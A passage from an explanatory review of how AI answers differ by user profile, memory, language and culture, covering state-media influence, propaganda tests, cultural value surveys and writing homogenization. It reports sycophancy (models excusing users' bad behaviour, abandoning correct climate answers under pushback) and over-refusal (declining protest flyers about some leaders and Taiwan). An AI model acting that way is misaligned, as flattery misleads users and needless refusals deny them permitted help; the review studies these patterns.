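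This is evidence against the idea that personal details in general make models endorse users' mistakes, but it does not rule out the 2024 pattern. The invented users ranged from high school graduates to postgraduates, and Kelley and Riedl did not compare them by education. If a model agreed more with less educated users and less with highly educated ones, the average could stay the same. Kelley and Riedl also did not test a profile without a stated error, whereas Poole-Dayan and colleagues did.

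Profiles did affect replies to questions with no agreed answer. In debates, a model acting as judge rated the personalized reply as more open to the user's view in 70.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. On personal advice, however, personalized replies were more likely to challenge how the user framed the problem.

### How memory could bring these differences into ordinary use

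A memory feature can add something like a biography to a question without the user writing one. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes how such systems usually work. They extract short notes from a conversation, retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a later conversation, and insert them into the text the model reads. If a user once asked for help with a cleaning job application and mentioned that he was still learning English, both facts could be added to his question about a vaccine months later.

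Models may also give such notes too much weight. In *OP-Bench*'s tests (2026), models' internal calculations gave stored details more weight than the question itself, and the models used these details even when they were irrelevant. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that details such as age, occupation and disability changed four models' written reasoning on open-ended questions, even when the final answers looked plausible. A user who sees only one answer would be unlikely to notice the change.

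The effect on real users probably depends on the model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers turned the students' conversations into memory profiles, then asked five models for advice on situations in which the user had behaved badly. Giving the models these profiles raised the share of replies that found no fault with the user by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change it significantly for GPT 5.1. The user's gender and politics made no significant difference. All the participants were at college, so the study could not compare people with different levels of education.

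### What a test on real users would need

A better test would recruit people who differ in education and first language, and have them ask questions in their own words, using accounts with real histories. Simulated users are a poor substitute. Seshadri and colleagues found that success rates with simulated users differed from those with real people by an average of 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

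Researchers could send each question with the person's own memory profile, with someone else's and with none. This would separate the effect of the person's writing from the effect of the identity stored in the profile, much as Reusens and colleagues did by swapping labels. Researchers would also need to count errors and refusals separately.

Smaller gaps take more answers to detect. About 30 answers per group would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as Claude's on SciQ in 2024, but detecting a difference between 94% and 93% would take roughly 9,500 per group, even if every answer were independent. A small study that found no gap could have missed one that affects many people.

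The test would also have to measure beliefs, because groups that get worse answers may not end up with less accurate beliefs. People may reject a condescending answer or check one that seems odd. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of a statement before and after reading a model's response. Researchers could use this method in a longer trial like *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people sought advice from personalized or ordinary models over five days. Personalization affected how they sought advice and shared information, which could change what a memory feature stores about them.

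## Does the language of a question change the answer?

When a government controls the press, language models tend to describe that government more favourably in the country's language than in English. Popular chatbots still reject most of the false stories foreign governments spread, at least when asked in English. There is less evidence on whether factual accuracy varies by language, but one test of climate knowledge found models less accurate in Swahili than in English.

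### How government text gets into training data

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that a government can influence a chatbot it neither owns nor regulates. If it controls what its country's newspapers print, official wording spreads across websites in the country's language, and AI companies collect those websites as training data. Censorship adds to the effect by removing criticism. Models draw more on Chinese text when they answer in Chinese, so someone who asks a question in Chinese should get more of the official view than someone who asks it in English. Six studies test parts of this argument, five of them using China as the example.

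In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched for official wording in CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers can use to train models. They already had 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from China's central government, and they added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". They called the combined set state-coordinated media. They counted a web document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Human readers judged that in at least 85% of the matches just above the cut-off, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source.

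About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched official text. The rate was much higher among documents that named political leaders or institutions, at between 3% and 24% depending on the name, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Most matching documents shared only some passages with the official text. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a company that left those sites out of its training data would still collect most of the copied text.

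Waight and colleagues note that the matching documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That comparison is a little unfair, because it includes wording copied anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When they also searched for wording copied from Wikipedia, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

Companies rarely disclose the training data for their commercial models, so the second study tested what the models had memorized. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave models the first half of each, and checked how closely they reproduced the rest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases closely enough to count as memorized. They did at least as well on these as on common phrases from other Chinese websites, even though the researchers estimated that the state phrases were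 less predictable.

### Does official text change a model's answers?

A model could memorize slogans without becoming more favourable to the government that wrote them. For the third study, the researchers started with Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese, and trained three copies further, each on a different set of Chinese documents. They then taught the original and the retrained models to answer questions, using the same English examples. The table shows how each model answered one question in Chinese, with the retrained models tested after 64,000 documents.

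| Text added | What it represents | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | The base model | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Random web text, without the matching documents | Ordinary Chinese writing | Yes, and the Communist Party leads its government |
| Other state-controlled news | The same topics and dates, without a script | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
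| Scripted news | The government's own wording | No, it is a democracy |

After further training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to questions about China that GPT-4o judged more favourable to the government than the base model's almost 80% of the time.

Ordinary national sentiment may be part of the cause, since people in most countries may write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do, even without government direction. Random Chinese web text did make the model more favourable, but scripted news had a larger effect, which national sentiment alone would not explain. The subject matter can't easily explain the difference either, because the unscripted news covered similar topics in the same years and had a weaker effect.

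The comparison is still incomplete because none of the three sets consisted of Chinese writing from places with a free press. The unscripted articles also came from state-controlled media, and censorship affects much of what people in China post online. Articles from Taiwan, or from independent Chinese-language outlets elsewhere, would have better shown what Chinese writers say about the government when they can criticize it.

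Llama was also trained on the scripted articles last, and models tend to give more weight to recent training text. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among a vast amount of other text. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism, but it can't establish how strong the effect is in ChatGPT or Claude. Training on scripted news also made the model's answers more favourable in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing systems share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

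### The same question in Chinese and English

The fourth study was an audit of commercial models. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which was which. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce.

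Using a language model as the judge, the researchers tested more systems on a larger set of questions. The answer to the question in Chinese was more favourable to China 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. For Anthropic's models, the figures were 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, possibly because the Chinese press covers those countries in a friendly way. There was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

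These percentages show how often one answer is more favourable than the other, but give little indication of how much. Suppose judges scored each answer from 0 to 100 for favourability. If a model's Chinese answers always scored 1 point higher, they would win every comparison. If they scored 20 points higher on half the questions and the same on the rest, they would win only about 75%, although the average difference would be ten times as large.

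Researchers' questions may also differ from the ones people ask. The fifth study therefore used 822 requests about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models were again more favourable in Chinese. In a sample of Chinese political conversations from WildChat, 30% sought information or opinions, while half asked the model to write something, such as a school essay or a document for work. Teachers and colleagues may therefore read a model's account of Chinese politics without asking for it.

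### Why it matters where a language is spoken

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Spanish would not meet this threshold. A model that answers in Spanish has learned from newspapers in Spain, Mexico, Argentina and many other countries, and no single government controls them all. Turkmen does meet it, and a model answering in Turkmen probably draws its knowledge of Turkmen politics largely from text written under Turkmenistan's media laws.

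Waight and colleagues asked two GPT and two Claude models about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more often the national-language answer was the more favourable one. In the freest countries, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the English one was slightly more favourable. The researchers did not find the same trend when they used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so the models were not simply more positive about everything in some languages.

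This result is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom may also be poorer and have less text online, and either could affect a model's answers. The China studies make media control the more plausible cause, but nobody has repeated the training experiment with news from Turkmenistan or Vietnam.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, some of them harmless, and base their conclusion on how well the results fit together. Their collection of state-coordinated media covers only part of the Chinese state's influence on the press. A clean comparison would also require a commercial model trained on everything except state-controlled text, which they did not have. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for the political science website Good Authority, they add that they have no evidence that governments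 have deliberately tried to influence models, but they expect governments to try in future.

### Results for newer models

By the time the paper appeared, companies had largely retired the models it tested, so the researchers repeated several of the studies on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Messing, a co-author, all the newer models were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the less press freedom a country had, the more answers in its national language tended to favour the government. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. The ranking of countries is therefore very consistent, but the differences between answers could still be small.

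The reruns handle refusals differently from the paper. In the original tests, a refusal went to the judge like any other response and usually lost. *Model Audit*, part of the paper's companion website, drops a question if the model refused it in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 22.5%. If a model answers a question about Xi Jinping in English and refuses it in Chinese, English and Chinese speakers get very different service, but the new scores don't reflect this. The models are also scored on different sets of questions. In the *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

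DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows why a small gap between languages can be misleading. Its Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones in only 59% of comparisons, because the English answers were already strongly favourable, describing the political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", a phrase from Chinese state media. The *Cross-Model Audit* deals with this by comparing different models' answers in the same language. In that comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in both Chinese and English. An earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, gave more favourable answers than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions about China. Where American chatbots are unavailable, which models people can use may therefore affect the answers they get more than the language they type in does.

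Messing also reports that newer models complete state media phrases far more often than older ones. An increase is likely because larger models generally memorize more, but part of the reported increase may come from differences in the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and given room for longer replies.

### Do chatbots repeat foreign propaganda?

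A false story is easier to check than a favourable description of a government, which is a matter of tone and emphasis. Chatbots handle false stories fairly well in English. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports a test that NPR, an American broadcaster, ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In July 2026 they asked the six most commonly used chatbots in the United States 30 questions, two about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral and the other assumed that the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

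On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six corrected the one about the monastery. The scoring was strict. Meta AI repeated a false report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, and its answer did not count as a debunk even though the sixth paragraph mentioned that it could find no official confirmation.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, counting a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often, so people who read only the summaries would have got worse answers than people who used a chatbot. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's did not. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. The sample was also small,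 at 15 stories.

NPR's results are compatible with those of Waight and colleagues, because a chatbot can reject the story about the monastery and still describe a president warmly. NPR also asked only in English, the language in which the political audits found less favourable answers about governments that control the press. Asking the same 30 questions in Russian, Chinese and Persian could show whether speakers of those languages get the same protection.

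Chatbots with web access can read sources in languages the user doesn't know. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that some conspiracy theories had been debunked only in Turkish, and that a chatbot found the debunking and summarized it for him. A person who searched only in English would have missed it.

When chatbots do repeat false stories, the reason may be a lack of better sources. In a small study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and Makhortykh (2025) found little evidence that Russia was "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web with disinformation, as some researchers had warned. They suggest that chatbots may cite Kremlin-linked sites when no credible site covers the subject. Chatbots may also be unable to read the credible sites that exist. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from an American think tank, points out that many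 leading Western news organizations charge for access and block AI companies' web crawlers, while state media are free. Languages with few independent news outlets probably have more of these gaps, so their speakers may be more exposed to false stories even if no government is targeting chatbots.

The developer also matters. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that NewsGuard tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media, and that the models repeated or failed to correct the claims 60% of the time. The American chatbots in NPR's test failed about a quarter of the time, but the two tests used different claims, so their results are only roughly comparable.

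Some governments now run such tests. The government-backed Estonian Language Institute ranks dozens of models by whether they avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its propaganda (Ars Technica: *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda*, 2026). The ranking could help speakers of a small language choose a system, but it also gives a government a say in what counts as propaganda.

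### Which leaders will a model criticize?

AI models can respond differently to questions in English depending on which government the questions are about. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions on free expression, tested ten models from six companies for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It compared how the models handled prompts about five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). All the prompts were in English and came from Australia.

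The models refused 14% of requests for a protest flyer or satirical limerick about the freer places and 34% of those about the more restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59% respectively, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none and 30%, and Grok 4 Fast never refused. (The report's figures for several of the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models conflict.) Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every requested flyer against Donald Trump and King Charles but none against Xi Jinping. In one refusal, it wrote that it couldn't make such material about "any other political leader" either.

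Some replies referred to local law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticize the King of Thailand, citing the country's law against insulting the monarchy, which does not apply in Australia. But models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, and law alone does not explain the results for Taiwan. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, where criticism is legal, compared with 7.5% for the other four free places.

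The models' opinions mostly leaned the other way. They refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of governments. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the freer places, often citing democracy or civic duty. However, they were less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments, usually because of the danger to protesters.

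In English, then, these models' refusals mainly affect what people can produce, and don't simply favour authoritarian rulers. A Thai exile who wants a flyer gets less help than a British protester does. The Board used only English, so its study doesn't show whether the exile would get more or less help by asking in Thai. It also tested the models through developers' interfaces, and a finished chatbot may behave differently.

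### What readers might make of these answers

None of these tests measured what readers believed afterwards. A favourable answer may have little effect on a Chinese speaker who already agrees with it, or who recognizes the official phrases and discounts them. It could have more effect on someone who trusts an American chatbot to be independent of Beijing. Waight and colleagues worry most about this second reader, and describe models as "laundering" state media because readers can't see where the answer's wording came from. Experiments on who changes their mind after talking to AI (covered later) are better evidence of these effects than any audit.

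The effect also depends on what people would otherwise have read. The audits compare a chatbot's answers in one language with its answers in English, but many people in Turkmenistan cannot read English and might otherwise read a state newspaper. Suppose the newspaper has a slant of 0.8 towards the government, while the chatbot's answers have a slant of 0.3 in the national language and 0.1 in English. An audit would correctly show that national-language speakers get more slanted answers than English speakers. But a reader who switches from the newspaper to the chatbot gets less slanted information than before, and may become more critical of the government. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to compare chatbots' answers with local news and then follow readers over time.

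People who read two languages can partly protect themselves from slanted answers by asking the same question in both. People who read only one cannot compare the answers unless they ask for a translation, and they have little reason to suspect that the answers differ. Within a country, people who read two languages are probably more likely to have a degree or to have lived abroad, so the slant could affect less educated people more.

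### Are the facts right in every language?

On factual questions, the gap between languages may depend more on how much text a model has learned from in each language than on politics. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on what models know about climate change. The researchers tested up to 33 models in 13 languages (allAfrica, *AI Gets Climate Science Right*, 2026). The models answered 90% of neutrally worded questions correctly (Kitson, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, 2026).

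A separate part of the research compared English with Swahili, which has far less online text for models to train on. EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) reports that average accuracy was lower in Swahili. A shortage of text is a more likely explanation than state control. People speak Swahili in several countries, so no single government could easily dominate what a model learns from it.

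Waight and colleagues expect official influence to be strongest in languages that have little training text and are spoken mainly in one country. These are also the hardest languages to study. Their software could identify 160 languages in a large archive of web pages, but they kept only those that commercial models could write well enough to test. The results therefore leave out people whose languages the models write badly, and these people may get the least reliable answers.

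A difference between languages need not be a mistake. Waight and colleagues also examined vaccination schedules, which vary from country to country, and their results suggest that public health bodies can influence models in much the same way as state media do. Whether a language belongs mainly to one country again appeared to be important. A Danish parent who asks in Danish when a child should have a measles vaccine probably wants the Danish schedule, and an answer that matched the English one might be less useful. The same sensitivity to language that favours a government in one case could give people better local advice in another. (Language may also affect which cultural values a model expresses, a subject the next section covers.)

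In the climate research, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points across 15 models when users repeatedly disputed a correct answer, EconoTimes reports. If those models started near 90%, they would have ended below 60%. The drop was more than twice what Kelley and Riedl found when a user stated one mistaken belief about philosophy, although the questions and models were different. People who reject climate science are presumably the most likely to argue with a correct answer, so they could get more wrong answers than other users even if the models were equally accurate in every language. A country with many such people would then get worse information on average than one with few.

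## Whose values and ways of thinking do AI systems carry?

On international surveys of values, most language models answer more like people in rich Western countries than like people elsewhere. AI writing suggestions have made Indian and American writers sound more alike, with the Indian writers' style changing more. No experiment appears to have compared how AI changes beliefs or reasoning across cultures.

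### Placing a model on a cultural map

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries the same questions about religion, family, work and politics. Researchers measure a model's cultural position by giving it some of these questions and comparing its answers with each country's.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) found that five of OpenAI's GPT models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on a map of values. The map is based on answers to ten questions, such as how important God is and whether abortion can be justified. Its two axes are the combinations of questions on which countries' average answers differ most. One axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. The other runs from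 traditional to secular values. A model's position is calculated from its ten answers in the same way as a country's.

Other early work reached similar conclusions. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave models psychological tests and found that their answers most resembled those of people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The more culturally distant a population was from these societies, the less the models' answers resembled its members' answers (a correlation of −0.70). Durmus and colleagues (2023) combined questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's polls into a larger test of whose opinions models represent.

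### Do newer models still lean West?

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the mapping with 12 models, many of them small or old, from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused to answer questions that the map requires. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half of the map.

Their exact positions are much less certain. A model may answer differently when researchers repeat or reword a question, so Nguyen and Ahmad compared this noise with the differences between models:

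**noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models**

In 42% of the combinations of model and question, the ratio was above 1, meaning the noise was larger than the differences a researcher wants to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer about the acceptability of homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, which is as far apart as some countries are.

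The ratio compares models with one another, not with countries, so it is a good reason to doubt that one model is more "Swedish" than another, but a weaker reason to doubt that models as a group lean to one side. A bigger problem is that Nguyen and Ahmad asked their questions only in English, which could have caused part of the lean.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues tested larger models in seven languages in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026). They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, then scored, from 0 to 1, how far each model's answers were from the distribution of human answers. The models' English answers were on average 0.31 to 0.36 away from those of people surveyed in each language. Asking the models in that group's language instead of English changed the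 distance by about 0.01 or less for three models and increased it by 0.034 for Qwen.

Part of this distance is unavoidable. Suppose 62% of people in Kenya agree with a statement and 38% disagree. A model that agrees would score 0.38 even though it matches the majority, and so would any Kenyan who agrees. Asking a model to predict how someone from a named country would answer gives better evidence of a Western default. This greatly improved the scores for Jordan, Egypt, India and China, but improved them little or made them worse for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the default answers probably needed less correction.

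A model's country of origin doesn't fully determine its values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) concludes that American values persist in Chinese models, though it also cites research that found Chinese models more collectivist than American ones. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* reports that models from Arabic-speaking countries differ again, often favouring figures associated with free-market economics.

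### Why survey answers may not predict conversation

People are more likely to ask a chatbot what to say to a daughter who wants to leave home than to ask it to rate abortion from 1 to 10. The model's values then show through the considerations it includes in its answer and how much space it gives each.

A model may also refuse to answer a survey question and still give advice on the subject. Llama 3.1 8B refused every version of the questions on homosexuality and abortion, which are among the best at distinguishing cultures. Safety training probably causes many of these refusals, so the models that companies train most carefully may become the hardest to measure with surveys.

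The evidence on whether models' survey answers predict their behaviour is mixed. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites research in which the Western lean in those answers did predict behaviour. It also cites research on real use, in which the values a model expressed depended on the task and partly mirrored the user's own. The same model might therefore express different values to a conservative Moroccan and a liberal Dane, whatever its survey answers.

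Surveys also leave out how a model talks about a culture, so a ten-question survey would not detect stereotyping in its replies. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) gave three fairly small models 376,000 questions from Reddit forums about seven countries. They checked whether each reply was written as if by an insider of the community and whether it generalized about a whole nationality. Mistral's model did both most often, and Meta's did both least often. The same Meta model also judged which replies, including its own, were written as if by an insider, and a larger Meta model judged which ones generalized. Human checkers accepted only 71% of the labels that marked a reply as generalizing, so the amount of stereotyping is uncertain.

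### Does language change a model's style of thought?

Psychologists distinguish between analytic thinking, which means focusing on an object and its properties, and holistic thinking, which means paying more attention to context and relationships. In a classic study, when describing a scene, Japanese participants mentioned more of the background than Americans did. Psychologists also distinguish people who see themselves mainly as independent individuals from people with an interdependent orientation, who see themselves mainly through their relationships.

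Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave GPT a large set of tests of thinking style and social orientation in Chinese and English. Its answers were more holistic and interdependent in Chinese, and more analytic and independent in English. MIT Sloan, where Lu works, reports the same pattern for ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. A bilingual person who asks about a family quarrel could therefore get more advice about keeping the peace in Chinese and more about personal wishes in English.

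This result is compatible with the finding that asking in a local language barely helps. Lu and colleagues compared a model's answers in two languages with each other, while Wedgwood and colleagues compared model answers with local people's answers. Asking in Chinese can make a model's answers more "Chinese" on some traits, yet they can still differ greatly from what people in China say.

Other researchers dispute how solid the pattern is. Sun and Wang (2025) challenge the study directly in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) tested Chinese and American models in both languages to separate the effect of the language from that of the developer. It argues that models have an emergent "machine culture". Even if the language effect is real, these studies test what models write, so they can't establish that a person who reads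 holistic answers starts to think more holistically.

### Indian and American writers with the same AI

The most direct evidence of an effect on people comes from *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024). The participants were 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country all their lives. Each wrote three short pieces in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and a fourth asking their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o offered suggestions of up to ten words to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, whenever they paused. They could accept a suggestion with one key. The rest wrote without suggestions.

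The model's first suggestion was always Christmas for a festival and pizza or sushi for a food, but it switched to Indian suggestions once the writer had typed enough context.

Both groups saved time. The Indians' average fell from 278 seconds to 180 (35%) and the Americans' from 232 to 161 (30%), but the difference between these reductions was not statistically significant. The abstract's claim that Americans gained more refers to productivity per accepted suggestion, which is a person's whole writing speed, rather than the speed they gained, divided by the number of suggestions they accepted. This measure therefore falls for anyone who accepts more suggestions, and the Indians accepted 25% of them, compared with 19% for the Americans. The Indians also edited suggestions in slightly more of their pieces (63.5% compared with 59.4%), but this difference could be due to chance.

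The evidence on style is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues used a model to represent the meaning of each piece of writing as a list of numbers, then measured the similarity between pairs of pieces on the same topic, with 1 as the maximum. Similarity between Indian and American writers was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The researchers also compared AI-assisted writers from one country with unassisted writers from the other to see whose style had changed. AI brought the Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to the Americans' unassisted style, and the Americans' writing 0.12 closer to the Indians'.

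A simple classifier trained to guess a writer's country was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5% when they wrote with it. On the leave requests, where nobody had to name a food or festival, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above guessing. Better grammar did not explain the change, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

The loss is easier to see in individual essays. One participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali. Another, who used AI, wrote of sweets, gifts and "happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any holiday. There is less evidence that AI changed what people chose to write about. Three Indian participants who used AI named sushi as their favourite food, and none of those writing without it did, but the share who chose Christmas was almost the same with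 and without AI (14% and 12.5%).

The experiment involved few people, and some of its tests treated thousands of pairs of their essays as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Most of the Indian participants had a degree and all worked on an English-language platform, so their style may have been closer to the American one from the start.

### The effect also runs the other way

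A later experiment suggests that AI changes how Americans write just as easily when its style is foreign to them. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write to a supervisor in their own language. Each wrote one email alone, one from a direct AI draft and one from an indirect AI draft full of apologies and polite requests.

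With the direct draft, the Japanese writers used 3.7 fewer markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words than when they wrote alone. With the indirect draft, the American writers used 4.9 more. When the draft suited their own culture, either group's use of these markers changed by about half a marker per 100 words or less.

This is partly because participants' final emails consisted mostly of the draft's words (over 85% on average), so a draft further from their usual style was bound to change the result more. The researchers had also picked the drafts with the strongest contrast, so ordinary drafts would probably have smaller effects. All three models tested wrote in a more Japanese style when asked in Japanese.

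The Japanese participants also had more exposure to the drafts, with 97% asking for both, compared with 64% of the Americans, some of whom preferred to write in their own voice. The comparison of styles left out everyone who did not ask for both.

### From similar writing to similar thought

AI also makes people within a culture write more alike. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, it increased similarity among the Indians and among the Americans by about the same amount. *Technohybridism* (2026) lists related findings, including that AI story ideas made individual stories more creative but also more alike. Most of these studies covered a single session or a limited sample, so they can't show whether people's own ideas narrow over the years.

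Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, explains the pattern by combining two causes. Models are trained to produce probable text, which pulls their answers towards the average, and people accept those answers to save effort. In the second part of the theory, a person accepts the AI's text if:

**p(AI) × B − c(AI) > p(own) × B − c(own)**

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that the text will succeed, B is the benefit of success, and c is the effort. Writing in a second language raises c(own) and may lower p(own), so the formula predicts that second-language writers will accept more. The Indian participants did accept more, but the study didn't test this explanation.

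Ghafouri also argues that homogenization may increase overall variety, because people can combine ideas across fields more easily if AI puts each field's specialist knowledge into the same plain terms. This depends on people questioning and recombining what AI gives them, and Ghafouri offers it as a theory to test. A common style might also help an Indian and a Brazilian understand each other's traditions, but the Diwali essays suggest that it can remove the details worth sharing.

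### Do people's values or beliefs change?

The existing experiments on values do not compare cultures. Rahman and colleagues had 200 American adults advise strangers on dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before advising on one dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. Everyone then read short descriptions of people with different values and rated how well each description fitted them on a six-point scale.

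Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a chatbot moved 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal values, such as achievement, and away from social ones, such as tradition and care for others. The difference had disappeared by the next task, and people's rankings of their values did not become more similar.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models' Western lean explains the direction of the effect. This is possible, since all three models had the same effect, but the experiment did not test it. There are other possible explanations: the conversations took longer than the reading, and talking through a dilemma with anyone might bring personal ambitions to mind. Testing the Western-lean explanation would require models with different leanings and participants from several countries.

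A chatbot designed to persuade can have longer-lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot told to change their judgments, and the changes were still there two weeks later. That study did not compare cultures either, so it remains unknown whether a model with Western values changes an Egyptian's beliefs more or less than an American's. The effect could be larger because the answers are less familiar to the Egyptian, or smaller because the Egyptian rejects them.

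### Can a model adapt to a culture?

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) names three ways to change a model's cultural position: training it for a culture, asking in another language, and cultural prompting, which means telling the model which culture to expect. Cultural prompting takes the least effort, and Tao and colleagues found that it brought later GPT models closer to local values in 71% to 81% of countries and territories.

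Wedgwood and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt matters a great deal. The table shows how much each kind of prompt reduced the distance between a model's answers and local people's answers, as a percentage of the distance for the model's default English answers. A negative figure means the distance grew.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
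| Local language only | −1 | −3 | 3 | −11 |
| "I am from" a country | 2 | 6 | 10 | −2 |
| "Answer as if you are from" it | 9 | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| How would someone from there answer? | 21 | 6 | 20 | 11 |

GPT-5.4 can evidently predict local opinion better than its usual answers suggest, but users who only mention their country get little benefit. Prompting improved its answers most on religion and least on trust in institutions and democracy. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated the trust in institutions that Indians reported, and it also overestimated Latin Americans' optimism about science. Prompting also doesn't help people using an autocomplete tool that takes no instructions, like the one in the experiment with Indian writers.

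Governments and companies can instead build local models. Wedgwood and colleagues tested three, for Arabic, Russian and Hindi. None improved as much as GPT-5.4 or Gemini when asked to predict local opinion, and the Arabic model, Jais, got worse. However, the score measures how far each model moves from its own default. A local model that starts close to local values has little room to improve, so the result does not prove that its everyday answers suit people less. The local models were also much smaller than GPT-5.4 and Gemini. A country that wants a model as capable as the leading ones would have to pay far more, and the model could still pick up official views if much of its training data came from state media, as Waight and colleagues showed for Chinese.

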